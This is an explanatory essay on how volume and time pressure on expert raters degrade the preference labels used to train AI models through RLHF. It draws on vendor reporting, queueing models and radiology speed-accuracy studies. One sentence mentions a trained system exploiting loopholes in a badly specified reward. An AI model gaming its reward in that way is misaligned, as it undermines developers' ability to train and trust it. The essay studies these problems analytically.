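# How volume and time pressure lower the quality of expert labels used to align AI models

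## How expert judgements become training data

AI developers pay doctors, lawyers, programmers and scientists to judge what their models write, and train the models on those judgements. A rater is a person paid to judge, rank or correct model outputs. An expert label is a judgement that needs specialist knowledge to get right. Throughput pressure is any demand for more labels per hour or per week than qualified raters can produce with their usual care, whether through a timer, a quota or a deadline. Under this pressure, raters may spend less time on a judgement, or it may go to someone outside the field, and the model can learn the resulting mistakes.

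Suppose a doctor asks a chatbot what dose of apixaban, a blood thinner, to give an 82-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation who weighs 58 kilograms and has healthy kidneys. A rater sees two answers. Answer A is two sentences long and recommends 2.5 milligrams twice a day. Answer B runs to several tidy paragraphs and covers stroke risk well, but recommends 5 milligrams twice a day because her kidneys are healthy. Answer A is correct, because the US prescribing information halves the usual dose for patients who meet two of three criteria: an age of 80 or more, a weight of 60 kilograms or less, and a high level of creatinine in the blood. She meets the first two. A cardiologist who knows this rule and stops to apply it picks A, and the record of that choice is a preference label.

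*Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (2026), a paper on models that read medical images, notes that the decisive difference between two answers is often a short span of text, such as the words that name the side of the body.

### From the order to the label

A lab that wants its model to give better answers about heart medicine usually goes to a vendor, a company that recruits raters and sells their work. Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) names Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing among them. The lab and vendor agree on written instructions, and the labels arrive in weekly batches. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a small contract, worth about $500,000, might run for six weeks. The lab expects to discard more of the early batches, while raters are still learning the task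 and the instructions are still being revised, and hopes for its main gains from the later ones.

A lab cannot easily wait for the right cardiologist, partly because vendors book scarce specialists weeks ahead and the lab's slot is hard to move. Preference labels are also less useful if they arrive after the lab has moved on, because they work best when they compare answers from the current model or a close relative of it. Lambert adds that human-written example answers do not have this restriction and that buying them is less of a time crunch. This account is a practitioner's description of how the work runs, not a measurement of how deadlines affect quality.

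The vendor then has to find a rater. At Mercor, an AI system gives applicants an interview tailored to their field, and staff review the result. Fortune (2026) reports that the company hired 30,000 contractors in 2025. Raters with scarce knowledge are expensive, and in October 2026 recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys and $170 for condensed matter physicists, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Matching each task to a rater who knows its subject is called expertise matching. A high hourly rate does not guarantee a match, since even an excellent dermatologist is an out-of-expertise rater on the apixaban question.

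Raters often know little about where their work goes. Josh Dzieza's feature for The Verge, which the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 carried as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), follows one of them, a writer given the pseudonym Katya. Katya joined several hundred people writing prompts, ideal answers and checklists for a Mercor project, where managers referred to the customer only as "the client". Each task took hours and then went to other workers for review.

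The vendor may check labels by slipping in gold questions, which are tasks with known answers, or by giving the same item to several raters and measuring inter-rater agreement, meaning how often they choose the same label. If raters disagree, someone must combine their answers, for instance by majority vote. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that the right checks depend on the rater's role. Some raters extend the lab's own preferences to new cases, and the lab may overrule them freely. Others supply evidence about facts that the lab cannot judge for itself, and expertise should decide who gets those tasks. The apixaban comparison is a question of fact. A reviewer who knows no cardiology can confirm that the rater followed the format but cannot independently check the dose.

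### From the label to the model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the standard method for using preference labels to shape a model's behaviour. Its appeal is that people can compare two answers even when they could not define quality in advance, so nobody has to write a formula for a good answer. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace the method to the difficulty of specifying a reward for complicated tasks. If the reward is badly specified, the system can exploit its loopholes.

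1. The lab takes a language model and trains it on examples until it can follow instructions.
2. The model produces two or more answers to the same prompt, and raters record which they prefer.
3. The lab trains a second model, the reward model, to score answers in a way that predicts those choices.
4. The first model, now called the policy, writes new answers. The reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

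The best-known published case is InstructGPT, an OpenAI system that Ouyang and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. About 40 contractors provided the human labels. The team used roughly 13,000 prompts with example answers, 33,000 with rankings, and 31,000 with no human labels. In the last stage, a reward model trained on the rankings scored the system's answers, so the system was trained toward whatever the reward model had learned from the raters, including any mistakes.

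To collect comparisons faster, the InstructGPT team showed raters between four and nine answers at once and asked for a ranking. Ranking nine answers produces 36 pairwise preference labels. These labels are not independent, because a rater who misjudges one answer can make up to eight of them wrong.

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry formula, a standard model of paired comparisons. Write r(A) for the score of answer A and r(B) for the score of answer B. Then

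P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose the reward model gives the correct apixaban answer (A) a score of 2 and the incorrect one (B) a score of 1. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that raters will choose A about 73% of the time. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, since only the difference matters. During training, the penalty for each label is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the recorded choice. If the label favours A, the penalty is 0.31 and training widens the gap between the scores. If a rater mistakenly chose B, the penalty is 1.31 and training narrows it.

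The formula has no term for who the rater was or how long the rater looked. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026), a paper on clinicians who override AI recommendations, argues that RLHF researchers in general have begun to model differences in what raters prefer, but not in how competent they are to judge. A cardiologist's considered choice and a dermatologist's guess therefore count the same unless the lab deliberately weights them differently.

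*ProMedical* (2026) argues that a choice between two answers doesn't show how much better the preferred one is or why the rater preferred it. The preferred answer may also be wrong, since a rater can prefer one answer even if both give the wrong dose.

Labs differ in how they use preference labels. Direct preference optimization trains the policy on the labels themselves, without a separate reward model. The *QuarkMed Medical Foundation Model Technical Report* (2025) instead describes using two reward models. The first was trained on hand-labelled data and then used to select the pairs that trained the second, a Bradley-Terry model. Both methods still depend on the original human judgements, and in QuarkMed's case a modest number of those judgements shaped a larger dataset.

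### What else experts make, and who still makes it

In 2025 and 2026, labs bought more than preference labels from experts. Experts also write demonstrations, which are complete example answers for the policy to imitate, and rubrics, which are checklists for grading an answer. A rubric for the apixaban question might award points for the correct dose and subtract some for ignoring the patient's weight. Experts also make safety judgements, such as flagging harmful advice or probing a model for dangerous failures.

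AI has taken over some parts of this work more than others. According to Lambert, models now write most demonstrations, except for some of the hardest reasoning problems. A human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while one from a model costs less than a cent, and academic studies find the two comparable. Yet leading labs still buy human preferences and treat them as a competitive advantage. Both models and people write rubrics. A language model can draft one from a question and a reference answer, while doctors and Mercor's contractors write others by hand. In safety work, people write the principles for Anthropic's Constitutional AI and a model applies them to pairs of answers, but physicians still do safety testing for OpenAI.

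Some developers reuse old expert text instead of collecting fresh expert comparisons. *PrivMedChat* (2026) took existing physician replies as the preferred answers and had a small language model, told to act as a non-expert, write the rejected ones. This produced between 10,000 and 50,000 pairs without anyone comparing answers. In a closely related set-up, *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* always marked the reference answer as preferred. Its model got better at predicting which answer was marked as preferred, but it copied the length of the references and became no more accurate.

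### Training labels and evaluation ratings

Training labels change the model, while evaluation ratings only measure it. If a rater wrongly prefers the 5-milligram answer when labelling training data, the model becomes slightly more likely to give that answer. The same mistake in an evaluation doesn't change the model, but it makes the test score wrong, which may mislead whoever decides whether to release the model.

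Published counts of expert reviews often don't separate training from evaluation. In January, OpenAI reported in *Introducing OpenAI for Healthcare* (2026) that more than 260 physicians had reviewed over 600,000 model outputs and that their feedback had "directly informed model training". By June the count had passed 700,000, and OpenAI wrote in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) that the feedback was turned into rubrics and evaluation criteria. OpenAI does not say in either announcement that the reviews trained a reward model, so they can't be counted as 700,000 preference labels. The June announcement does include one clear case of evaluation, in which a separate panel of physicians compared model answers with answers written by other doctors, across 3,500 reviewed responses.

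Evaluators can also test the reward model itself. For *Med-RewardBench* (2025), three general practitioners judged pairs of medical answers on six qualities, and the researchers checked how often AI judges agreed with them. Labs use rubrics both to train models and to grade them, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). An error in a rubric used for both could distort the training and then keep the test from detecting the damage.

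### Two routes from volume to error

A vendor with ten cardiologists, each working 20 hours a week and spending ten minutes on a comparison, can produce 1,200 labels a week. If the lab asks for 2,400 a week, the deadline is fixed and no more cardiologists are available, the vendor can cut the time per comparison to five minutes or send half of the tasks to people who are not cardiologists. A hurried cardiologist may not stop to apply a dosing rule they know, while a rater without cardiology training may never learn that the rule exists, even with plenty of time. These problems need different remedies, and a vendor under enough pressure can have both.

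Label errors can be random or systematic. A random label error is unrelated to the content of the answers, as when the cardiologist decides on A but clicks B by accident. A systematic label error consistently favours or disfavours answers with a certain feature, as when a rater who cannot check the dose chooses the longer answer every time. Length is then a surface cue, a feature that anyone can see without knowing the subject. Extra labels can average out random errors, but they repeat systematic ones.

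Haste and lack of expertise can each cause both random and systematic error. A cardiologist with two minutes left may skim and reward the tidier answer, which is a systematic error, while a rater working outside their expertise may simply guess, which adds random error. Lambert offers a rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but low in bias, while AI labels are the reverse. This may well hold as a comparison between the two sources, but it doesn't establish that any particular group of raters has low bias. Lambert warns in the same book that human preference data can favour long answers, certain formatting, flattery and even the way an answer begins.

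### Where the evidence has to come from

In the ideal experiment, a lab would give comparable raters the same comparisons under different quotas, train a reward model and a policy on each set of labels, and see which policy gives worse advice. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick complained in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) that very little was public about reward models, and that has not changed much. Contractors work under non-disclosure agreements. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

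The evidence therefore has to come from other fields. Crowdsourcing researchers can give out thousands of small tasks with known answers and vary the time limit or the pay, which makes cause and effect fairly clear, but most of these tasks don't need a specialist. In medicine, where specialists do the work, hospitals can record how many scans a radiologist reads in a shift, and a biopsy or an expert panel can later show which readings were wrong. But reading scans is a radiologist's ordinary work, so error rates from it may not carry over to an unfamiliar task like comparing two fluent paragraphs from a chatbot.

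Reports from vendors and their workers give the most direct evidence of how labelling is done. They can show that rushed or mismatched work happens, but seldom how often. To study the later effects on training, machine learning researchers deliberately corrupt a known share of preference labels and measure the resulting reward model. This isolates the effect of the errors but depends on a guess about what real raters' mistakes look like.

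## How rising volume puts tasks in front of the wrong raters

Suppose a lab orders 2,000 medical comparisons a week, and each one takes a physician 20 minutes to judge carefully. The vendor has 40 physicians who each work 10 hours a week. Their 400 hours are enough for 1,200 comparisons, and the vendor can't recruit more physicians in time. The project manager has to decide what to do with the other 800.

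The manager could let the extra tasks wait for the physicians. The backlog would then grow by 800 a week, and by the end of a six-week contract the lab would have 7,200 of the 12,000 labels it ordered. The physicians would need another four weeks to finish, and by then the lab may have moved on to a newer model.

Cutting the time per comparison from 20 minutes to 12 would let the same 400 hours cover all 2,000, but the physicians would have to skip some of what they do now, such as looking up whether two drugs interact.

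Or the manager could keep the 20 minutes and send 800 comparisons to generalists, meaning capable raters with no medical training. Suppose physicians pick the better answer 85% of the time and generalists 65%. Then physicians get 1,020 of their 1,200 labels right and generalists get 520 of their 800, so 77% of the 2,000 labels are correct. That leaves 460 wrong labels a week, compared with 300 if there were enough physicians to do all the work. The generalists do 40% of the work and make 280 of the 460 errors.

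On these numbers, hurrying the physicians beats bringing in generalists as long as the hurried physicians stay above 77%. A real manager would rarely know either figure, but would know how many labels went out, which is 2,000 in both cases.

### Why the queue never clears

Operations researchers measure this pressure as utilisation, the rate at which work arrives divided by the rate at which the staff can finish it. In the invented project, it is 2,000 / 1,200, or about 1.67. When utilisation is above 1, more work arrives each week than the staff can finish, so the queue keeps growing for as long as the orders continue.

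Queues can also get long when utilisation is below 1, because work arrives unevenly and some tasks take longer than planned. In the simplest textbook queue, with one worker and random arrivals, the average number of tasks waiting or in progress is ρ / (1 − ρ), where ρ is utilisation. That gives 4 tasks at a utilisation of 0.8, 19 at 0.95 and 99 at 0.99. The 12-minute plan brings utilisation to exactly 1, so if one physician takes a week off, 50 comparisons go undone and nobody has time later to catch up. To lower utilisation to 0.9, the manager would have to cut the time per comparison again, to 10.8 minutes.

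A labelling vendor can always keep its queue from growing by accepting worse labels. Massoulie and Xu (2016), in *On the Capacity of Information Processing Systems*, study a pool of experts who inspect a stream of jobs to work out a hidden label for each one. They point out that with no accuracy requirement, the operator could make up the labels without inspecting any jobs, and the queue would never grow. Capacity is therefore meaningful only once the buyer has set a tolerable error rate, which they write as δ.

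The paper then calculates how many experts the system needs for a given error rate, δ. Each inspection adds evidence about the label, and the operator needs an amount roughly proportional to ln(1/δ) before releasing the job. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% therefore takes about 50% more experts, since ln(1,000) is 1.5 times ln(100). This result is exact only as the error rate approaches zero, so it is a poor guide to the invented project, where raters are wrong 15% to 35% of the time. Higher accuracy still takes more experts, though. A lab that orders more labels needs more expert hours to keep the same accuracy, and unless it states an accuracy target, the vendor is free to deliver less accurate labels.

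### Who should get which task

Sending work to generalists is sometimes the better choice. In one of Massoulie and Xu's examples, a product has failed because of its network, its hardware or its software. Generalist inspectors know a little about all three areas, and each specialist knows only one. Sending every job straight to a specialist wastes the specialist's time when the guess about the area is wrong. It works better to have a few generalists narrow the problem down and a specialist confirm it. If network faults suddenly become common, generalists may have to take on more inspections.

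This is safe because the generalist's opinion is only a first estimate, and the job goes back for more work if the specialist's inspections don't confirm it. In the invented project, the generalist's choice is final. Massoulie and Xu also assume that the errors of different inspections are independent, so that evidence adds up as more people look, but raters' errors are not independent when they all favour the longer answer.

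*Adaptive Matching for Expert Systems with Uncertain Task Types* (Shah, Gulikers and colleagues, 2017) proves that giving each expert the tasks they are most likely to solve can reduce the number of tasks a group completes. In its smallest example, two experts each make one attempt an hour. Half of the incoming tasks are easy, and both experts always solve them. The rest are hard, and one expert solves them on half of all attempts while the other never does. Nobody can tell which kind a task is until an attempt on it fails. Both experts are more likely to solve a new task than one that somebody has already failed, so under this rule both keep taking new tasks, and the hard ones build up waiting for the only expert who can solve them. The pair can then keep up with 0.8 tasks an hour. If the stronger expert switches to the hard tasks when many are waiting, the pair can keep up with 1 an hour.

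The team also simulated a larger system, with skills estimated from the accepted answers of 2,000 users of Math.StackExchange, a question-and-answer site. Assigning questions at random kept the queue under control up to an arrival rate of about 2.2. Giving each expert the most suitable question raised that limit to 3.82, and also taking the queues into account raised it to 4.10. Most of the gain therefore came from matching questions to expertise. Poor matching reduces the number of questions a system can handle as well as producing bad answers.

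Unlike in preference labelling, a task in this model leaves the queue only when somebody has solved it, as when the person who asked a question accepts an answer, so a mismatch between task and solver causes delay. A preference task leaves the queue as soon as a rater clicks, even if the choice is wrong, so a mismatch causes an error that may go unnoticed.

In the cases so far, the operator knew what each expert was good at, but a vendor that has just hired several hundred people does not. *Matching while Learning* (Johari, Kamble and Kanoria, 2016) models a platform that knows what each job requires but has to learn each new worker's abilities from the results of their jobs. In its example, experts do both easy and hard jobs well, novices do only easy jobs well, and there are too few easy jobs for everyone, so some experts have to take hard ones.

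Johari and colleagues call mistaking a novice for an expert "catastrophic", because the platform will keep giving that person hard jobs. Mistaking an expert for a novice does little harm here, since some experts will be doing easy jobs anyway. The platform should therefore demand much stronger evidence before calling someone an expert than before calling them a novice. But a manager who still has 800 comparisons to get labeled late in the week has a strong incentive to accept weaker evidence that someone is an expert.

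A platform also has to use some jobs to test what each worker can do, and the loss per job is greater when workers leave early. In the harder cases, the unavoidable loss per job is proportional to log N / N, where N is the number of jobs a worker does before leaving. That is nearly seven times as high for someone who does 100 jobs as for someone who does 1,000, though the ratio is rough because the formula describes the limit for long careers. The model also assumes that the platform sees after every job whether it went well. This makes the vendor's task look easier than it is, because someone who buys a judgement about bladder cancer treatment usually doesn't see whether it was right.

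### GlobalLogic and the rule against skipping

The fullest public account of these pressures is Varsha Bansal's article in The Guardian, based on interviews with ten current and former workers at GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary. The company's raters judge the output of Google's Gemini chatbot and of AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows with its search results. The sociologist Antonio Casilli (2025) reprinted the article in full in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*.

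GlobalLogic started this work in 2023 with 25 "super raters", according to three of the workers, and expanded the team to almost 2,000. Pay started at $21 an hour for super raters and $16 for generalist raters. Most early recruits were teachers. Others were writers, people with master's degrees in fine arts and a few specialists, such as physicists with doctorates. Small groups of super raters had highly specialised knowledge. According to Slashdot's summary of a WIRED report, super raters needed a master's degree or a doctorate, but that requirement doesn't prevent a physics question from going to someone with a degree in creative writing.

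Time limits also shrank. One worker who joined in early 2024 had 30 minutes per task at first and 15 about six months later. In that time she had to read, check and rate responses of roughly 500 words. WIRED later reported a limit of five minutes. Another worker describes the basic task as choosing between two responses. At an ordinary reading speed of 250 words a minute, reading two 500-word responses takes four minutes. That leaves 26 of the 30 minutes for checking, 11 of the 15 and one of the five.

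Rebecca Jackson-Artis, a writer, joined in the autumn of 2024 and had less than a week of training. She was first told that quality mattered more than quantity, but within days her managers were asking why a task had taken her an hour. Two months later, she says, a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done".

In December 2024, Google changed which tasks raters could skip. Under the earlier guidelines, raters without "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)" had to skip the task, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which draws on internal guidance seen by TechCrunch. The new guidelines required raters to keep prompts that needed specialist knowledge, "rate the parts of the prompt you understand", as quoted by Android Authority, and add a note that they did not know the field. Raters could still skip tasks for two reasons, missing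 information and harmful content, according to Kowatek's repost of Engadget's updated article.

Under the old rule, raters could leave unfamiliar questions for somebody else. If there weren't enough qualified people, unrated questions would pile up and a manager could see the shortage. Under the new rule, almost any rater could complete almost any question. The quoted wording gives no reason for the change, so linking it to volume is an inference, though a fairly natural one.

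A partial rating can be useful, because someone who knows no oncology can still tell whether an answer is rude or ignores half of the question. If Google used the notes to send answers on to specialists, the arrangement would resemble the generalist-first system of Massoulie and Xu. But the notes did no good if Google simply averaged these ratings with all the others.

A super rater on the US west coast told Bansal that he could not handle several of the questions he got each day. He had recently had to check one answer on astrophysics and another on mathematics, though he said he had "no knowledge" of either subject. Jackson-Artis had to enter details about chemotherapy for bladder cancer, which she was not qualified to do, and kept imagining a newly diagnosed patient searching for the information she was editing.

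A second rater often judged the same case, and the two met to settle any disagreement. One worker says that in practice "the more domineering of the two" bullied the other into changing the rating. If so, their agreement was weak evidence that the rating was right.

The evidence consists of worker accounts and leaked documents, and none of it measures an error rate. The rule against skipping is the best-supported part, because TechCrunch saw the text, but the many articles about it, including Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area*, go back to that one leak. The cut from 30 minutes to 15 is one rater's experience. The ten interviewees are a small and probably discontented sample of a team of 2,000, and Google has perhaps 12,000 raters across seven to ten contractors, according to The Nation (2025). The accounts establish that some raters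 judged responses outside their expertise, but not what share of labels this affected.

Google disputes the workers' fears about the effect of the ratings. It told The Guardian that the ratings are among many data points that help it measure its systems, but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, most of these ratings are evaluations rather than training labels.

But the word "directly" doesn't rule out an indirect effect. According to Slashdot, internal documents seen by WIRED suggest that GlobalLogic was using the human ratings to train a system to rate responses automatically. Mistakes in the ratings could then reach a later model through that system. Jackson-Artis also says that she entered information into the model, which is hard to reconcile with a role limited to measurement. The public record doesn't establish whether the ratings affected the model.

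### The same complaints at Appen, Outlier and Mercor

Raters at other firms complained about pace before GlobalLogic's did. In May 2023 a contract worker at Appen, which also rated answers for Google, wrote to the US Congress that the speed of the work would make Bard, Gemini's predecessor, "faulty" and "dangerous". Two months later Bloomberg interviewed workers at Appen and Accenture. According to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, some earned as little as $14 an hour for reviewing Bard's answers at great speed. These complaints came before most of GlobalLogic's expansion, so one badly run contractor can't explain them all. Google may have been the source of the pressure, though, since all three firms worked for it.

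Mercor is a better test because its customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers*, a feature by Josh Dzieza, appeared in The Verge and New York Magazine in March 2026 (Almost Social, 2026). Dzieza spoke to more than 30 people who work for data companies. Nearly all of those at Mercor said that as projects went on, the demands rose while the time allowed and the pay fell. One retail expert wrote difficult prompts, and her target time per task fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half.

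Dzieza also explains where this pressure comes from. A lab finds that its model is weak at chemistry and orders data from a vendor, which hires chemists. They deliver a batch, and the project stops while the lab checks the effect on the model. The lab then asks for something slightly different, and the new tasks take longer than the vendor assumed when it set its price. The vendor has to cut pay or get people to work faster. This can happen even when there are plenty of chemists.

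Workers were recruited at very short notice. Katya, the writer whose first Mercor project was paused two days after she joined, received her next offer at 6:30 on a Sunday evening, with an onboarding call 45 minutes later. On that project, managers announced new tasks half an hour ahead, and everyone rushed to claim them before they ran out. This system favors whoever is free and quick, and it gives a vendor little chance to learn what people are good at, as Johari and colleagues recommend, unless the vendor carries its records from one project to the next. A worker writing for Longreads (2026) went through seven projects on four platforms between February and April 2026, and each dismissal came without warning.

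Some Mercor workers who exceeded the target time switched off the tracking software and kept working unpaid. The extra time may have improved their labels. But the recorded times would be too short, and a manager who used them to plan the next batch would think the target was realistic.

Mercor told Dzieza that project work can pause or end at any time as the client's needs change, and that many complaints came from people who had expected a full-time job. It told Longreads that it tries to give as much notice as it can. Mercor did not address the effect on quality in either reply.

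The evidence that raters were given tasks outside their expertise is weaker for Mercor than for GlobalLogic. Dzieza describes labs narrowing a project until only organic chemists may stay on it, which is strict matching by expertise. His interviewees complain much more about speed, confusion and insecurity than about having to judge subjects they don't know. The evidence is weaker still for Outlier, the platform Scale AI uses to recruit expert raters. Dzieza reports that Scale AI advertises more than 700,000 people with degrees and was settling a lawsuit that accused it of misclassifying its workers as independent contractors. A large pool of graduates makes good matching possible, but neither fact shows who received which task.

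### Has higher pay ended the shortage?

Vendors can reasonably answer much of this by pointing out that they now pay far more than Appen did in 2023 and have much larger networks. By November 2025 Mercor was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day, according to Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*. Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, argued in Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work* that Mercor can pay some poets $150 an hour because a model can apply what one excellent poet teaches it for billions of users. The same reasoning should make a lab willing to pay a cardiologist for the full 20 minutes.

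Some fields have no shortage of people. Mercor's writers and designers were begging for tasks. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce of laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, recent graduates with advanced degrees and employees who take a second job in the evenings. Most of these groups have spare time because their professions have too little work for them. Practising cardiologists are more likely to belong to the last group, with a few hours a week to sell.

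The high rates are also far from universal. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compared the median hourly rates advertised on platforms' public job boards for roles open to US residents on December 4, 2026. In law, medicine and finance, the median was $300 at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. These are only advertised rates, and the category is broad enough to hide differences between the jobs, but a 12.5-fold gap makes it unlikely that every buyer of medical labels is competing for the same physicians. Pay has also fallen in places. Business Insider reported that when Mercor ended a large project for Meta in November 2025, it offered the contractors similar work for less money. According to Dzieza, the rate fell from $21 an hour to $16.

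Network size is a poor measure of capacity because capacity depends on how many hours people work. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Divided among them, $1.5 million a day is $350 each per week, or seven hours of work at $50 an hour. This is only a rough check, since the two figures are a few months apart and the $50 is a guess, but it suggests that many of the 30,000 work only a few hours a week.

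A vendor can have enough raters overall but too few of the kind it needs. Suppose the vendor in the invented project doubles its network to 80 physicians. It can now handle 2,400 comparisons a week, and overall utilisation falls from 1.67 to 0.83. But suppose 600 of the 2,000 weekly comparisons concern heart drugs and only 10 of the 80 physicians are cardiologists. Those 10 can judge 300 a week, so utilisation in cardiology is 2, even though the vendor can truthfully report spare capacity overall. Unless the cardiologists spend half as long on each comparison, 300 comparisons about heart drugs must wait each week or go to physicians in other specialties, such as dermatology.

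Better models can reduce capacity further, at least for experts who write questions that a model gets wrong. The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* describes a linguistics expert who could find three or four such questions a week with OpenAI's o3, but only one or two with GPT-5. This is one person in one field, and writing questions that defeat a model is a different job from comparing two answers. But if all of a vendor's experts slowed down as much, the vendor would need about twice as many to fill the same order.

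## What less time does to a qualified rater

In the hypothetical project, cutting the physicians' time per comparison from 20 minutes to 12 is better than bringing in generalists only if the physicians stay above 77% accuracy. Their accuracy would depend on the speed-accuracy trade-off, which is people's tendency to make more mistakes when they decide faster.

### How accuracy grows with time

Psychologists usually explain the trade-off with models in which evidence builds up over time. A physician comparing two answers notices one thing after another. Most of these clues point to the better answer, but some point the wrong way. Suppose the clues arrive at a steady rate and are independent of each other. After t minutes, the evidence for the better answer has grown in proportion to t, while the random error in it has grown only in proportion to √t. If the physician has to choose at that moment,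 then

P(correct) = Φ(c√t),

where c measures how informative each minute is, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

This curve gives 50% accuracy at zero minutes, the same as a coin toss. Setting c to 0.232 gives 85% at 20 minutes, as in the invented project. Accuracy is then 82% at 15 minutes, 79% at 12, 77% at 10 and 70% at 5. The first five minutes add 20 percentage points, and the last five add between three and four. The 12-minute plan produces about 420 wrong labels a week, slightly fewer than the 460 from bringing in generalists. Cutting the time from 12 minutes to six would lower accuracy by another seven points.

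Real judgements don't follow such a smooth curve. Accuracy can level off well below 100%, because extra thinking doesn't supply a fact the rater never learned. It can also change abruptly. If looking up the apixaban dosing rule takes three minutes and settles the question, shortening the time limit lowers accuracy only slightly until the rater no longer has time to look it up, and then accuracy drops sharply.

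Experiments show the levelling off. In one laboratory study of chest X-rays, radiologists missed more cancers when they saw an image for a second or less than when they had four seconds, but four seconds was about as good as unlimited time. The point at which more time stopped helping depended on the case. Radiologists nearly always noticed obvious cancers within a quarter of a second, and sometimes missed subtle ones however long they looked.

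*The impact of speed and bias on the cognitive processes of experts* (Trueblood, Holmes and colleagues, 2018) compared how time pressure affects experts and novices. The researchers showed 37 undergraduates and 19 pathologists images of single white blood cells and asked whether each was a blast cell, a type associated with acute leukaemia. Participants had five seconds to answer in some rounds and one second in others. The researchers measured discriminability, which is how well someone tells the two kinds of cell apart, regardless of any general lean towards one answer. The accuracy figures below are converted from discriminability, assuming no such lean.

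| Group | Discriminability, 5 seconds | Discriminability, 1 second | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates | 1.45 | 1.22 | 77%, falling to 73% |
| Less experienced pathologists | 2.22 | 1.86 | 87%, falling to 82% |
| More experienced pathologists | 2.73 | 2.50 | 91%, falling to 89% |

Only the undergraduates' drop in accuracy was statistically significant, but that is weak evidence that expertise protects against time pressure. Each group had only nine or ten pathologists, and the less experienced ones lost at least as much accuracy as the students. Trueblood and colleagues fitted an evidence-accumulation model to the answers and found that time pressure made both students and pathologists decide on less evidence.

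Pathologists given one second still did better than students given five. This suggests that hurrying experts is better than replacing them, at least when the task is to recognise something at a glance. The students had also just received a short training session on blast cells, while a generalist judging a question about heart drugs might not get comparable training.

### Radiologists reading at double speed

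Comparing two chatbot answers takes minutes, so experiments on CT scans are closer to a medical rater's work. Radiologists also face pressure to read more scans in the same time. *Workload for radiologists during on-call hours* (Bruls and Kwee, 2020) found that the on-call workload at a large Dutch hospital quadrupled between 2006 and 2020 while the number of on-call staff stayed the same, but it did not measure errors.

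In an experiment published in 2015, Evgeniya Sokolovskaya and colleagues at Monmouth Medical Center in New Jersey tested how reading faster affected radiologists' accuracy. They first established how long each of five radiologists normally took to report on a CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis. Each radiologist then read 12 randomly assigned scans at normal speed and another 12, of similar complexity, twice as fast. Major misses rose from 6 in 60 cases (10%) to 16 in 60 (about 27%). Four of the five radiologists did worse at the higher speed.

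The review *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* (Iannessi, Beaumont and colleagues, 2024) misreports this result as a 25% increase in errors of omission. The original counts give an increase of 17 percentage points, or 167% in relative terms.

Because the researchers set the speed themselves, the difference is probably due to speed and not to harder cases or weaker radiologists. The size of the effect is much less certain because it is based on only ten extra misses by five people. In the interview *Increasing Speed Of Radiology Interpretations Increases Interpretation Errors* (2015), Sokolovskaya called for a larger study at several hospitals, with cases closer to an ordinary workload. Similarly, the radiologists Muroff and Berlin complained that many papers in the field are based on a few radiologists reading a limited number of scans, according to Radiology Business' *Do faster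 radiologists make more mistakes?*

An experiment by Edwards and colleagues gave a more mixed result. Fourteen radiologists read three batches of 30 images, each at a different speed. They raised fewer false alarms under time pressure, and nearly all coped with half their usual time, though they said they couldn't keep it up. Someone in a hurry may simply report fewer findings of any kind, so fewer false alarms don't necessarily mean better reading.

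Smaller time cuts can matter too. Trueblood and colleagues cite research on cytotechnologists, who screen slides of cells for signs of cancer, working with an automated imaging system. When their time per slide fell from 5 minutes to 3.7, the share of slides in which they found abnormalities dropped from 10.4% to 8.3%, and false negatives rose from 3.8% to 7.0%. US regulators had doubled the daily limit for people using such a system from 100 slides to 200.

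### Busy shifts and the trouble with correlations

Hospital records cover far more cases than these experiments, but nobody assigned the workloads at random. In *Effect of shift schedule and volume on interpretive accuracy*, Hanna and colleagues (2018) examined 2.9 million scans read for a remote radiology company, in which reviewers had found 4,294 major errors. Shifts with a major error averaged 119 scans, compared with 68 across all shifts.

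Shifts with errors averaged 119 scans, compared with 68 for all shifts, which is about what one would see if volume had no effect on the risk per scan. A shift with more scans has more chances to contain an error, even if every scan carries the same risk. If that risk were constant and small, the average size of the shifts with errors would be roughly the overall mean plus the variance divided by the mean. The standard deviation was about 60 scans, so the expected average is 68 + 60²/68, or about 121.

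The errors peaked between the tenth and twelfth hours of a shift, which suggests fatigue, unless radiologists were also reading more scans in those hours.

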